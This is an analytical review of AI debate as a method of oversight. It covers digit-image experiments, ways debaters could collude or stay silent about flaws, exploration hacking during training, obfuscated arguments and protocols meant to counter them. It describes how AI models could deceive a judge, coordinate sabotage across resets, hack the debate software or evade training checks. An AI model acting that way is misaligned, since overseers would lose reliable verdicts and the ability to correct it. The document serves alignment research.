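When debate training gives poor results, the cause may be the rules or the models' failure to learn the best strategy. A 2026 remake of the 2018 digit experiment separates these explanations by using players that calculate their best moves instead of learning them. The judge is a small neural network that sees four of an image's 36 square cells. In consultancy, one player names what the image shows and picks the four cells that best support its claim. In debate, the player names its answer and then shares the choice of cells with an opponent that tries to lower the judge's confidence in that answer. The images are handwritten digits, items of clothing and everyday objects, each in an original and a statistically altered version.

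First, the judge learned from randomly chosen cells and then stayed fixed, like the judges in the language experiments. The player's answer was right more often in debate than in consultancy on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. So with perfect play, the opponent protects a fixed judge.

The experiment then limited how hard the players optimised. A player chose at random among its best few moves, its best hundred, and so on up to all of them, instead of always taking the best one. As the consultant moved from random cells to the best ones, accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points, because the consultant was finding rare combinations of cells that misled the judge. In debate, accuracy hardly changed, because the opponent's cells disrupted such combinations. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than a consultant that revealed cells at random. Most of debate's advantage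 over a consultant that optimised fully therefore came from preventing exploitation, and weaker optimisation prevented it almost as well.

This would not work where useful evidence is rare, because someone has to search for it, and limiting the search also limits what the judge can learn. Random cells from a picture of a shoe usually look like parts of a shoe, but random lines from a novel rarely answer a question about the plot.

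In a second set of tests, the judge kept learning from the games and the correct labels, so it could adapt to players that chose cells strategically. Debate then lost its advantage. When the judge could see the player's claim, the digit answers were correct 94.4% of the time with consultancy, 93.3% to 94.1% with two-turn debate, and about 88% to 89% with four-turn debate. The judge mostly learned to accept the claim, and the player mostly named the right digit because the judge could detect enough false claims.

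These results suggest that debate's benefit in training may come largely from protecting a judge who cannot adapt. They do not show that debate is useless with a better judge. As in 2018, the players could only reveal parts of the image, and could not explain them to a judge who lacked the skill to interpret them. The players facing these learning judges also searched only a sample of the possible moves.

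The remake also compared rules for the opponent's answer. In these tests the judge saw only the four cells, and the debates had two turns:

| Rule for the opponent | Judge accuracy | How often the first player's answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer and only criticises | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Gives an answer before any cells appear | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| Gives an answer after all the cells appear | 87.8% | 88.1% |

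Under the second rule, the opponent often named the same digit as the first player, because any other digit would have lost. That digit was usually right, and the players weren't trying to deceive anyone. But when they agreed, their scores cancelled out whatever the judge saw, so neither gained by revealing useful cells. The judge did about as well as it had with random cells. Delaying the opponent's answer restored most of the judge's accuracy, because the first player had to reveal good evidence before the opponent agreed or disagreed.

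## When would two debaters collude, and which rules help or hinder them?

Debaters collude when they pursue a shared aim at the expense of a correct verdict. The players in the digit experiment often agreed on an answer, but they had no plan to deceive the judge. Debaters can collude without communicating, as long as each can predict that the other will cooperate. One debater would often only have to stay silent about a flaw in the other's argument. For example, Alice makes a false claim, and Bob, who knows what is wrong with it, concedes the claim or argues about something harmless.

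The judge sees only that both debaters accept the claim, which can happen for several reasons:

| Why both debaters accept a claim | Does the silent debater know of a flaw? | What might bring a flaw out |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | No, because there is none | Nothing |
| They share an error | No | A critic with different knowledge |
| One concedes to improve its own chance of winning | Possibly | A more accurate judge |
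| They collude | Yes | A larger reward for exposing it, or a critic outside the deal |

A debater can also lose the ability to find flaws. Irving and colleagues describe a possible training cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to point out lies, so one of them can go back to lying and win for a while.

A developer could look for collusion by taking a debater that left a claim unchallenged, showing it the same claim outside the debate, and rewarding it for finding errors. If it finds a flaw there that it didn't mention in the debate, a mistake shared by both debaters doesn't explain its silence. If it finds no flaw, that is weaker evidence, because a debater that recognises the test could hold back there too.

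An AI judge could collude too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that stands in for human judges and deliberately misrepresents their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

### Why zero-sum scoring should prevent collusion

The argument that debaters won't collude has five premises:

1. Each debater cares only about winning.
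2. The scores are zero-sum, so whatever helps one debater hurts the other.
3. Both debaters estimate their chances correctly.
4. A debater that knows of a flaw can make the judge see it.
5. Training has taught both debaters to take such opportunities.

Under the first three premises, no deal can leave both debaters better off. If Bob's silence raises Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, it lowers his from 50% to 10%. She has nothing to offer him in return, because each of them values only winning. Under the fourth premise, Bob has a better option than silence, and under the fifth, he takes it.

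In many games, players who meet repeatedly cooperate to avoid later retaliation. Irving and colleagues claim that this does not happen in debate, because a player in a repeated zero-sum game does at least as well by treating each round separately.

Suppose two equally good debaters, Alice and Bob, agree to take turns lying over 100 debates, and each keeps quiet about the other's lies. Each wins 50 debates, the same number they would expect from competing honestly. If Bob instead exposes Alice's lie in the first debate, he wins that debate. The worst Alice can do in return is compete as hard as she can in the other 99, and Bob still wins 49.5 of those on average. He averages 50.5 wins overall, so he has a reason to break the deal.

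### Debaters who want something besides winning

Bob's incentive to break the deal is worth only half a win in 100 debates, so a small interest in something else can outweigh it. Suppose both debaters also want the judge to accept falsehoods, and each accepted falsehood is worth 0.02 wins to each of them. In a single debate, Bob still exposes the lie, because a win is worth 50 times as much to him. Now suppose they expect about 100 more debates and don't know which will be the last. Exposing the lie gains Bob one win today but ends a deal that would get about 100 falsehoods accepted, which are worth two wins to him, so he does better by keeping quiet.

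The invented numbers illustrate how much the 2018 claim about repetition depends on the first premise. A developer can weaken such deals by withholding memory of earlier debates, because a debater without that memory cannot punish a betrayal. It also helps if the debaters know which debate will be the last. Bob would expose the lie in that debate because Alice could no longer retaliate. Alice would then have no reason to keep quiet in the debate before it, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier debate.

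A debater may be able to pursue a second aim without winning less often. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that several true arguments may be good enough to win, so a debater can pick the one that also serves its other purpose. They prove that this freedom exists in one mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, even when the verdict is correct. Two debaters might in principle use the same freedom to communicate without the judge noticing. The proof concerns a single debater, though, and colluders would want an incorrect verdict. The result is still relevant because zero-sum scoring controls who wins but leaves much of what the debaters say uncontrolled.

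### Copies of one model

Developers often set a model against a copy of itself so that neither side is stronger. If one copy has the goal of making the judge accept falsehoods, the other probably has it too, so the first premise is likely to fail for both at once. Copies can also predict each other well, which makes it easier to coordinate without communicating. A copy that doesn't expose the other's lie has good reason to expect the same treatment when the roles are reversed.

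Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about copies that work separately. In their proposal, an AI system does research in an isolated data centre, and the operator resets everything after each run. They assume that sabotage takes several bad actions within one run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run consists of 200 actions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, only about one run in 25,000 contains that many. But five runs contain ten bad actions on average, so copies that coordinated across runs could carry out the sabotage. Resetting the system removes their messages and memories, but each copy may still expect the others to reason the same way and act on that.

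Training can still work when the debaters are copies of the same model. In the training loop that Kenton and colleagues used, the program compared different versions of one turn. If exposing a flaw wins more often than staying silent, the program reinforces exposing it, regardless of what the other copy loses. The danger comes from a model that already considers both copies' interests when deciding what to try.

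Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Knowing that Alice was lying would help an honest Bob, but the same access might also help a colluding Bob check whether she intended to keep her side of the deal.

### Scores that reward both debaters

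A developer can also give debaters a common interest by accident. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a zero-sum game, but warn that other rewards could lead to "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Their two examples are rewarding both debaters if both answers seem good and penalizing both if the debate is inconclusive.

The penalty looks sensible because inconclusive debates are useless to the judge. But suppose Bob notices a hard-to-explain flaw in Alice's argument. He gains one point if he wins the debate and loses one point if he loses it. If he doesn't mention the flaw, the judge picks a winner on general impressions. The probabilities in the table are invented.

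| Bob's choice | Wins | Loses | Inconclusive | Expected score if inconclusive debates count as zero | Expected score if they cost each debater a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the flaw | 40% | 10% | 50% | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Keep quiet | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Bob points out the flaw when inconclusive debates count as zero but keeps quiet when they carry a penalty, and the penalty gives Alice the same reason to keep quiet about flaws in his argument. The penalty produces more verdicts by suppressing the objections that the judge most needs help with. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues more generally that the zero-sum assumption is critical and that several seemingly helpful changes might break debate. The logarithmic scores in Michael and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, because the debaters' combined score was highest when the judge stayed undecided.

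A zero-sum rule may not hold if the debaters can interfere with it. Irving and colleagues consider a system that could hack the software running the debate so that both debaters win forever. One debater could win by reporting what the other is trying to do, but Irving and colleagues remain uneasy about this reply because it depends on debate already working well enough to correct a sudden, large betrayal.

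Debaters with zero-sum scores can also appear to collude when they misjudge their chances of winning. The models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, for example, overestimated theirs. Suppose Bob thinks he has a 60% chance of winning if he clears up a confusing point and a 75% chance if he leaves the judge confused. Alice makes the same estimates for herself. They cannot both have a 75% chance, but both will leave the point alone. Each is trying to beat the other, so this is not collusion, but the judge loses the same information as if they had colluded.

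### How much a concession tells the judge

The less a judge can rely on the five premises, the less it should infer from a concession. As an invented example, suppose that half of all claims are true and that an opponent that competes normally concedes 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 100 claims, it concedes 40 true ones and five false ones, so the probability that a conceded claim is true is 40/45, or about 0.89.

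Now suppose that the debaters collude in some share *c* of debates and concede everything in those. The probability becomes

(0.8 + 0.2*c*) / (0.9 + 1.1*c*).

| Share of debates with collusion | Share of claims conceded | Probability that a conceded claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.62 |
| All | 100% | 0.50 |

If the debaters always collude, a concession gives the judge no information and leaves it at its initial 50%. Even occasional collusion is harmful, because colluders concede more claims per debate than honest opponents and so make a disproportionate share of the concessions.

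The calculation assumes that colluders make as many true claims as other debaters. If every claim in a colluding debate were false, the probability that a conceded claim is true would fall to 0.57 with collusion in 20% of debates, and to 0.28 with collusion in half of them.

A judge with some ability to assess claims itself can work out when to stop accepting claims just because the opponent has conceded them. Suppose it assesses such claims correctly 70% of the time and makes its errors independently of the debaters. Under the assumptions in the table, it should trust its own doubts about a conceded claim once the debaters collude in more than about 30% of debates.

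Normal opponents challenge ten of the 50 true claims and 45 of the 50 false ones, so a challenged claim is true only 18% of the time. Colluders in this example never challenge anything, so the figure stays at 18% when some debaters collude.

A judge does not usually know how often debaters collude, but the developer could estimate it by planting claims that it knows to be false. If normal opponents conceded 10% of these claims and colluders conceded all of them, collusion in 20% of debates would raise the rate to 28%. Collusion would also raise the overall share of claims conceded, but so could easier questions. Neither measure would catch colluders who recognised the planted claims or staged disputes over unimportant ones.

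### Two agents tell the truth and three agree on an error

Debaters can also agree on a falsehood without exchanging anything except their answers. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, gives a mathematical example in which the number of debaters decides whether they all tell the truth or all give the wrong answer. The game works as follows:

1. Every agent knows which of two answers is true. The agents answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers.
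2. If the answers are unanimous, there is no debate and the user must accept the answer.
3. Otherwise, each agent presents evidence for its own answer in every round, and the user chooses the answer with more persuasive evidence in total.
4. One agent who gave the chosen answer, picked at random, receives one point. Two agents who gave it therefore expect half a point each.

In the first theorem, evidence for the truth is slightly more persuasive than evidence for the falsehood, so the truth wins when equal numbers of agents defend each answer. Otherwise the larger group wins. The agents also slightly prefer the user to be wrong. In the calculation below, each agent loses 0.1 points if the user reaches the right answer.

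The method is backward induction, which means working out the last agent's best choice first and then moving back through the earlier ones. With two agents:

- If the first agent told the truth, the second expects 0.4 points for agreeing (half a point minus 0.1) and −0.1 for disagreeing, because it would lose the debate.
- If the first agent gave the false answer, the second expects 0.9 for telling the truth and winning alone, and 0.5 for agreeing.
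- The second agent therefore always tells the truth. The first agent can foresee this, so it expects 0.4 for the truth and −0.1 for the falsehood.

Both agents tell the truth, even though both would prefer the user to be wrong. With three agents, the third expects the following:

| First two answers | Third agent tells the truth | Third agent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.23 | −0.10 |
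| One true, one false | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both false | 0 | 0.33 |

When the first two agents disagree, the third decides which side has the majority. It shares the point with one other agent either way, so its slight preference for a wrong verdict leads it to side with the false answer. The second agent can foresee this. If the first agent told the truth, the second gets 0.23 by agreeing and 0.50 by giving the false answer. If the first agent gave the false answer, the second gets 0.33 by agreeing and nothing by disagreeing. The second agent therefore gives the false answer in both cases. The first agent would be outvoted if it told the truth, so it gives the false answer too, and the user has to accept a unanimous wrong answer.

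Sornwanee's second theorem reverses both conditions, and the result reverses as well. The same calculation also covers the cases that neither theorem includes:

| More persuasive answer | What the agents slightly prefer | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | User is wrong | All true | All false |
| False | User is right | All false | All true |
| True | User is right | All true | All true |
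| False | User is wrong | All false | All false |

With two agents, the outcome depends on which answer would win a debate between them, whereas with three it depends on what they want the user to believe, even if only weakly. The unanimous error in the second row is not collusion, because both agents would prefer the user to be right, and each gives the false answer only because it would lose with the true one.

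The rewards for winning always add up to one point, however many agents there are. Zero-sum scoring protects the user less with three agents because one of them can be indifferent between the two sides, and can then follow any other preference it has without losing reward.

The three-agent error depends on assumptions that real debates may not meet. The agents only add evidence for their own answers and never refute anyone else's. The user adds up the evidence without considering why an agent chose it, so two agents with a false answer beat one with the true answer. If a single honest agent could convince the user against two opponents, dissent would earn 0.9 points and the unanimous error would disappear. The order in which the agents answer also matters. If all three answered at the same time, unanimous truth and unanimous error would both be stable, because a lone dissenter would lose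 either way.

The result also assumes that the agents know the truth, always find evidence for whatever they claim, and correctly predict how later agents will choose. Sornwanee's paper is a short, single-author preprint that has no experiment and only sketches parts of its proofs. The calculation for two and three agents is easy to check and is correct under its assumptions. It is a good counterexample to the idea that more debaters always make an answer safer, but it gives little evidence about how language models behave.

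### Would training remove the silence?

A 2025 paper by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlines a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one depends on the claim that debate training, which is meant to make the system honest, has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.

If Bob colludes by keeping quiet about a flaw he knows of, he passes up the reward for pointing it out. As long as he sometimes does point it out, training will reinforce that behavior, and his silence should disappear whatever his reasons for it were. A developer would therefore only need evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. It would not have to discover what the debaters secretly want.

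The reply works only if Bob sometimes raises the objection, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that has occurred and earned a reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration in training to influence the outcome. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that avoid good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

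Suppose a training program compares the rewards of eight attempts at each turn. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. If Bob exposes the flaw in 1% of his attempts, about one group in 13 contains an example to reinforce. If he exposes it once in a million attempts, only one group in 125,000 does, and training may end before one appears.

Exploration hacking can be complete or partial. A model that avoids every highly rewarded behaviour produces a flat reward curve, which looks like a failed training run and gives the developer a reason to investigate. With partial exploration hacking, the model earns high rewards in other ways and avoids only the behaviour the developer wanted. In a debate, Bob could win by attacking minor errors and never mention the falsehood that both debaters want to protect. The reward curve may be even less informative in self-play,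 because a model that plays both sides equally often under zero-sum scoring gets the same average reward whether or not the copies collude.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check for missing exploration, including these:

- *Further training of one side.* The developer freezes Alice and keeps training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, this is some evidence that she was already playing close to her best. But it could also mean that Bob is still holding back.
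- *A trusted model.* The developer samples many attempts from a model it trusts and uses the best to estimate how much reward exploration should bring. A trusted model that is much weaker than Bob may miss the flaws that only he can see.
- *Looking inside the network.* Researchers would use the model's weights or internal signals to judge whether training stopped because the debaters had reached their best strategies or because they had failed to explore.

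None of these yet provides a reliable guarantee. Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking a major gap in their case and say very little is known about how serious it is. Exploration also helps only if the judge rewards Bob for exposing the flaw. If the judge usually fails to understand the objection, thorough exploration will teach Bob to keep quiet about the flaw.

The reply therefore gives good reason to expect that training will remove silence a debater has picked up by accident, but much less reason to expect it to remove the silence of a debater that understands the training process and wants to stay silent. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training did overcome an instruction to give wrong answers, but the proposer was not trying to avoid the rewarded behaviour.

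### Has anyone observed collusion?

A limited search found no experiment in which two AI debaters deliberately colluded before a judge. The critics in the two 2026 training studies made the opposite mistake, attacking even correct solutions. This is the expected effect of zero-sum scoring on models with no shared aim.

The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that debaters won't collude, because researchers have usually assigned the debaters opposite answers, told them to win and given them no reason to prefer a false verdict. Researchers also don't seem to have measured how often a debater can find a flaw outside a debate but doesn't mention it during one. Experiments with models deliberately trained to collude would give better evidence of whether the rules and the training can prevent collusion. Buhl and colleagues call for this kind of experiment on exploration hacking.

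### How four rules change the prospects

A rule that lets debaters concede points mainly makes collusion harder to notice, because a colluder can let a false claim through with a concession that looks innocent. In the 2018 game, a debater that gave up its position lost, so an unexpected surrender stood out. Under a cede-or-challenge rule, concessions are routine. A debater still loses if its concessions decide the verdict, so the rule doesn't encourage collusion when the scores are zero-sum.

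A rule that ends the debate when the debaters agree helps colluders more, because neither has to lose. It also leaves the judge with less to examine, since the debaters never have to defend the answer. The Disagreement Resolution protocol has some of this weakness, as its agreement traps show even without collusion. Jiang and colleagues expect oversight of very capable systems to depend less on the judge's scrutiny and more on rules that enforce truth-seeking. But if training rewarded both debaters whenever the judge accepted a shared answer, they would gain from agreeing on anything the judge would believe. To counter this, developers could pick some unanimous answers at random and assign one debater to attack them under zero-sum scoring. This would restore the incentive to expose a falsehood, though it could not make an exploration hacker respond to that incentive.

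Isolated copies, as in cross-examination, make it harder for debaters to improvise a consistent lie, though copies of one model may give the same false answer without any contact. They also protect the judge only if the opponent chooses to question them. For example, in the protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the program adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. The result is random if either number is, so one honest debater is enough to prevent cheating, but nothing guarantees a random result if both follow a shared plan. The first debater also wins automatically if the second never objects. Isolation would do more against collusion if the judge or a separate program chose the questions.

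Using more than one critic could help most, provided that the critics really are independent. The table adds a second critic to the invented example about concessions and gives the probability that a claim is true when every critic has conceded it.

| Situation | One critic | Two critics |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Each critic colludes in 20% of debates, independently of the other | 0.75 | 0.90 |
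| Both critics collude in the same 20% of debates | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A second critic adds almost nothing if it colludes whenever the first one does, as two copies of the same model might. Models from different developers should be less likely to share an aim, but there seems to be no study of whether using them makes collusion harder in debate.

Irving and colleagues propose a related arrangement in which separate agents make the statements at each step and the judge scores each step separately. An agent then has no reason to defend a lie that another agent told earlier. However, the judge would have to assess individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall. A Go novice, for example, can count the final score but can't tell which moves were mistakes. A fixed total reward also no longer rules out deals when there are more than two players,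 because two players can both gain at the expense of a third.

Critics also lose much of their independence if they see one another's answers before giving their own, as the models in Shu's experiment did. In Sornwanee's game, visible answers let the second and third agents coordinate on the falsehood. A developer who uses several critics should therefore collect all their objections before any critic sees what the others have conceded.

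## How can a debate mislead the judge without collusion?

A debate can end in a wrong verdict even when the debaters do not collude to hide flaws they know of. The honest debater may be unable to find the flaw, or the judge may see the flaw but not recognise it as one.

### A flaw that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument has flaws that neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Standard tests quickly show that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a feasible time.

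Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers up to the square root into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he picks the half without the factor, the rest of the debate concerns a true claim and he loses. His chance of guessing correctly through ten halvings is 1 in 1,024. The same procedure worked for counting primes in the 2018 example because Bob could count the primes in each half.

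If an argument stands until somebody refutes it, Alice nearly always wins. The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says her argument has a flaw somewhere, because Alice can say the same about Bob's proof that the test is reliable. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who objects to it without pointing to a mistake.

Spot checks don't help much either. Suppose half of all such arguments are sound, each has 1,000 steps, and each unsound argument has one false step. If the judge checks ten random steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.3%. The judge would have to check 889 steps to reach 90%.

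Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge. Bob could explain that factors are very hard to find, so nobody's failure to find one proves much. Their more general worry is that a liar can build something similar for almost any false claim. They give a recipe in formal logic, where "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. To argue for a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false. She asserts A, and she asserts "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, and Bob must know whether A is true to say which. Alice then defends each assertion in the same way, using two more uncertain claims, B and C:

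1. If B, then A.
2. If step 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If step 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Steps 1 and 2 together prove A, and steps 3 and 4 prove "if A, then F". Exactly one of the four steps is false:

| Is A true? | Is the other claim true? | False step |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
| Yes | C is false | 4 |

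Each further level doubles the number of steps but leaves only one of them false. After twenty levels there are more than a million.

Alice looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and supports her answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make her answer easy to defend.

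Barnes and Christiano believe they could do this for every physics question they studied, and they published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments looked similar because they were also long and could fail at many points. In one honest argument, of which less than half was written out, the debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. This is good evidence that people can construct such arguments, but the team told a reader it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

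The earlier rules don't solve this problem. Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes its story, but Alice can keep to one story because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. The rule that penalizes a debater for choosing the next topic makes things worse for Bob. He incurs the penalty repeatedly without finding the flaw, just like a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument.

An experienced physicist might sense, from having solved many problems, that Alice's approach is suspiciously messy, but Bob may be unable to justify that suspicion to a judge without the same experience. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if, were it wrong, a random search would probably find a flaw in it. This is true of arguments short enough to search, and of arguments so robust that they fail only if they contain many flaws. Two later protocols roughly correspond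 to these two cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, Alice must write out her entire reasoning. This limits Bob's work because he can look for the mistake line by line instead of guessing where it is. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to write out a check for every possible factor. That would take more than 10^300 lines, so she can't make the argument.

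The rule also excludes true answers that would take too long to justify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 online essay, points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. The debaters could use recursion to explore only part of the long version, but then Bob again has to know which part contains the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves asked in 2023 whether an intermediate protocol could keep the honest debater's work manageable without requiring the full written argument.

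### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a protocol. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, without finding the false one. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Before the first round, Alice gives her answer and Bob gives the probability that the original claim is true. Alice receives a small initial reward that depends on how well her answer matches Bob's estimate. Each round then works as follows:

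1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low.
2. She breaks the claim into a few sub-claims whose answers settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The program randomly draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. It counts true as 1 and false as 0.
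5. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob's reward is always the exact opposite of hers.
6. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round, along with the probability that Bob gave it.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. Rewards are larger in later rounds.

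Under the protocol, Alice gains nothing from the hidden factor. She claims that the number is prime, and Bob gives this a probability of zero. She says that zero is too low, splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims for each one that it contains no factor. Bob replies that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination he considers possible makes the number composite, so whichever one is drawn agrees with his zero.

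Alice then picks one range, which Bob has given a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the judge can check that range directly. If Alice says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. If she does, the flaw was not hidden from her, and Bob could find it with a similar amount of work.

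A dishonest Bob can't win by doubting everything. Suppose three true sub-claims establish a true claim, and Bob gives the claim a probability of only 10%. If he admits that the sub-claims are probably true, the draw contradicts his 10% and he loses points. To stay consistent, he must give at least one sub-claim a probability of 70% or less. Alice picks that sub-claim and repeats the process until Bob contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him.

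### The stability assumption

Bob has a better chance if he can spread his doubt over many steps. In a chain of 12 steps that must all be true, he can give the conclusion a 10% probability while doubting each step by only 7.5 percentage points. If each step rests on another chain of 12, he can divide his doubt again, and Alice soon has almost nothing to win by exposing him.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. The chain has *ρ* = 12. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such arguments with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. If there are 12 studies, eight found the drug effective, and at least two of those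 eight must be wrong before the majority disappears, which gives *ρ* = 4.

| Argument | Smallest doubt about each sub-claim that puts the conclusion at 10% | The same after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 steps must be true | 7.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Eight of 12 studies support the claim | 22.5 points | 1.4 points |

The second argument leaves Bob with an error about 27 times as large after three rounds, if every round has the same structure.

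The main theorem has two parts:

- *An honest prover can win.* If Alice can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the depth of the recursion. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1/256.
- *A dishonest prover can't profit.* Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who needs only somewhat more computing power and limits her average reward to that same amount times the share of her answers that are right, plus a small error.

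Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so when that assumption fails, the protocol still guards against false arguments but rejects true answers. This makes it a poor fit for mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for empirical ones.

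The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof constructs him using a procedure that requires the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 69 billion for 12. If Bob actually needs about as much computation as the bound allows, even the example with 12 studies would be impractical, and debaters would have to use very few sub-claims in each round.

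The definition of stability is also delicate. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error that affected the main theorem, and three of the six authors found and corrected it for the 2026 version. The paper contains no experiments, so nobody knows yet whether language models would learn to give the estimates the theorem needs.

### How many judgements does a debate need?

If the debaters can find the flaw, the judge has very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work by the number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that the judge must read from the question and the transcript. In the simplest version, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, where each step produces a new value from two earlier ones. Bob gives the position of a step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads that position, the step's two inputs and its output.

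In a computation of *m* steps, giving a position takes log₂ *m* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits. This is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. For longer computations that still fit in a manageable amount of memory, the debaters hold an ordinary debate and then apply the same method to the steps the judge would take to decide it. The judge can't do much better than this. With *k* yes-or-no queries, its verdict can depend on at most 2^*k* bits, so it needs at least 20 queries for a question in which all of a million bits matter. Letting the judge choose queries at random could save at most about three queries.

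The paper treats the figure of 20 as a sign that oversight could take little human effort, but reading a bit is much easier than making a judgement. When the disputed step is a matter of opinion, the judge has to estimate how people in general would answer. In doubly-efficient debate, the number of human answers this takes is fixed but can still be very large. The protocol as Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote it in 2023 requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step, even if a shift of one percentage point in people's judgements changes the probability of the final answer by no more than one point. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

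The 2026 result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. The result therefore does not protect against obfuscated arguments. And if a verdict depends on only a few facts, a mistake about one of them can decide the debate.

### A judge who is wrong in a predictable way

A debater's best strategy depends on how the judge will rule, whether or not the ruling is correct. Suppose a judge believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones even in a vacuum. Alice can build a false argument in which this is the only false step. Bob finds the flaw immediately and uses recursion to narrow the debate to it, as intended, but the judge still rules for Alice because it believes the false step.

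Bob could still ask the judge to imagine a heavy and a light object tied together. If the light one slows the heavy one down, the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy one alone, but the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. This contradiction might change the judge's mind. The errors that matter are those the judge still makes after hearing the best explanation the rules allow. A debate format can reduce the number of these errors or give Bob more chances to avoid them, but every format ends in a judgement. If Alice can force the debate onto a question that the judge will still get wrong, she will do so under optimal play.

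A judge that is usually right offers less protection than its average accuracy suggests, because a dishonest debater can choose which argument to make. Suppose each of Alice's possible arguments rests on one false claim, a judge would believe one in five of these claims, and Alice can predict which ones. The table shows how often she has at least one argument that works, for a single judge and for a majority of nine judges whose errors are independent.

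| Arguments Alice can choose from | One judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% |

A jury protects well against a debater with few lies to choose from, but poorly against one that can try many, as a model does over many rounds of training. If all nine judges believe the same false claims, the jury is no better than one judge.

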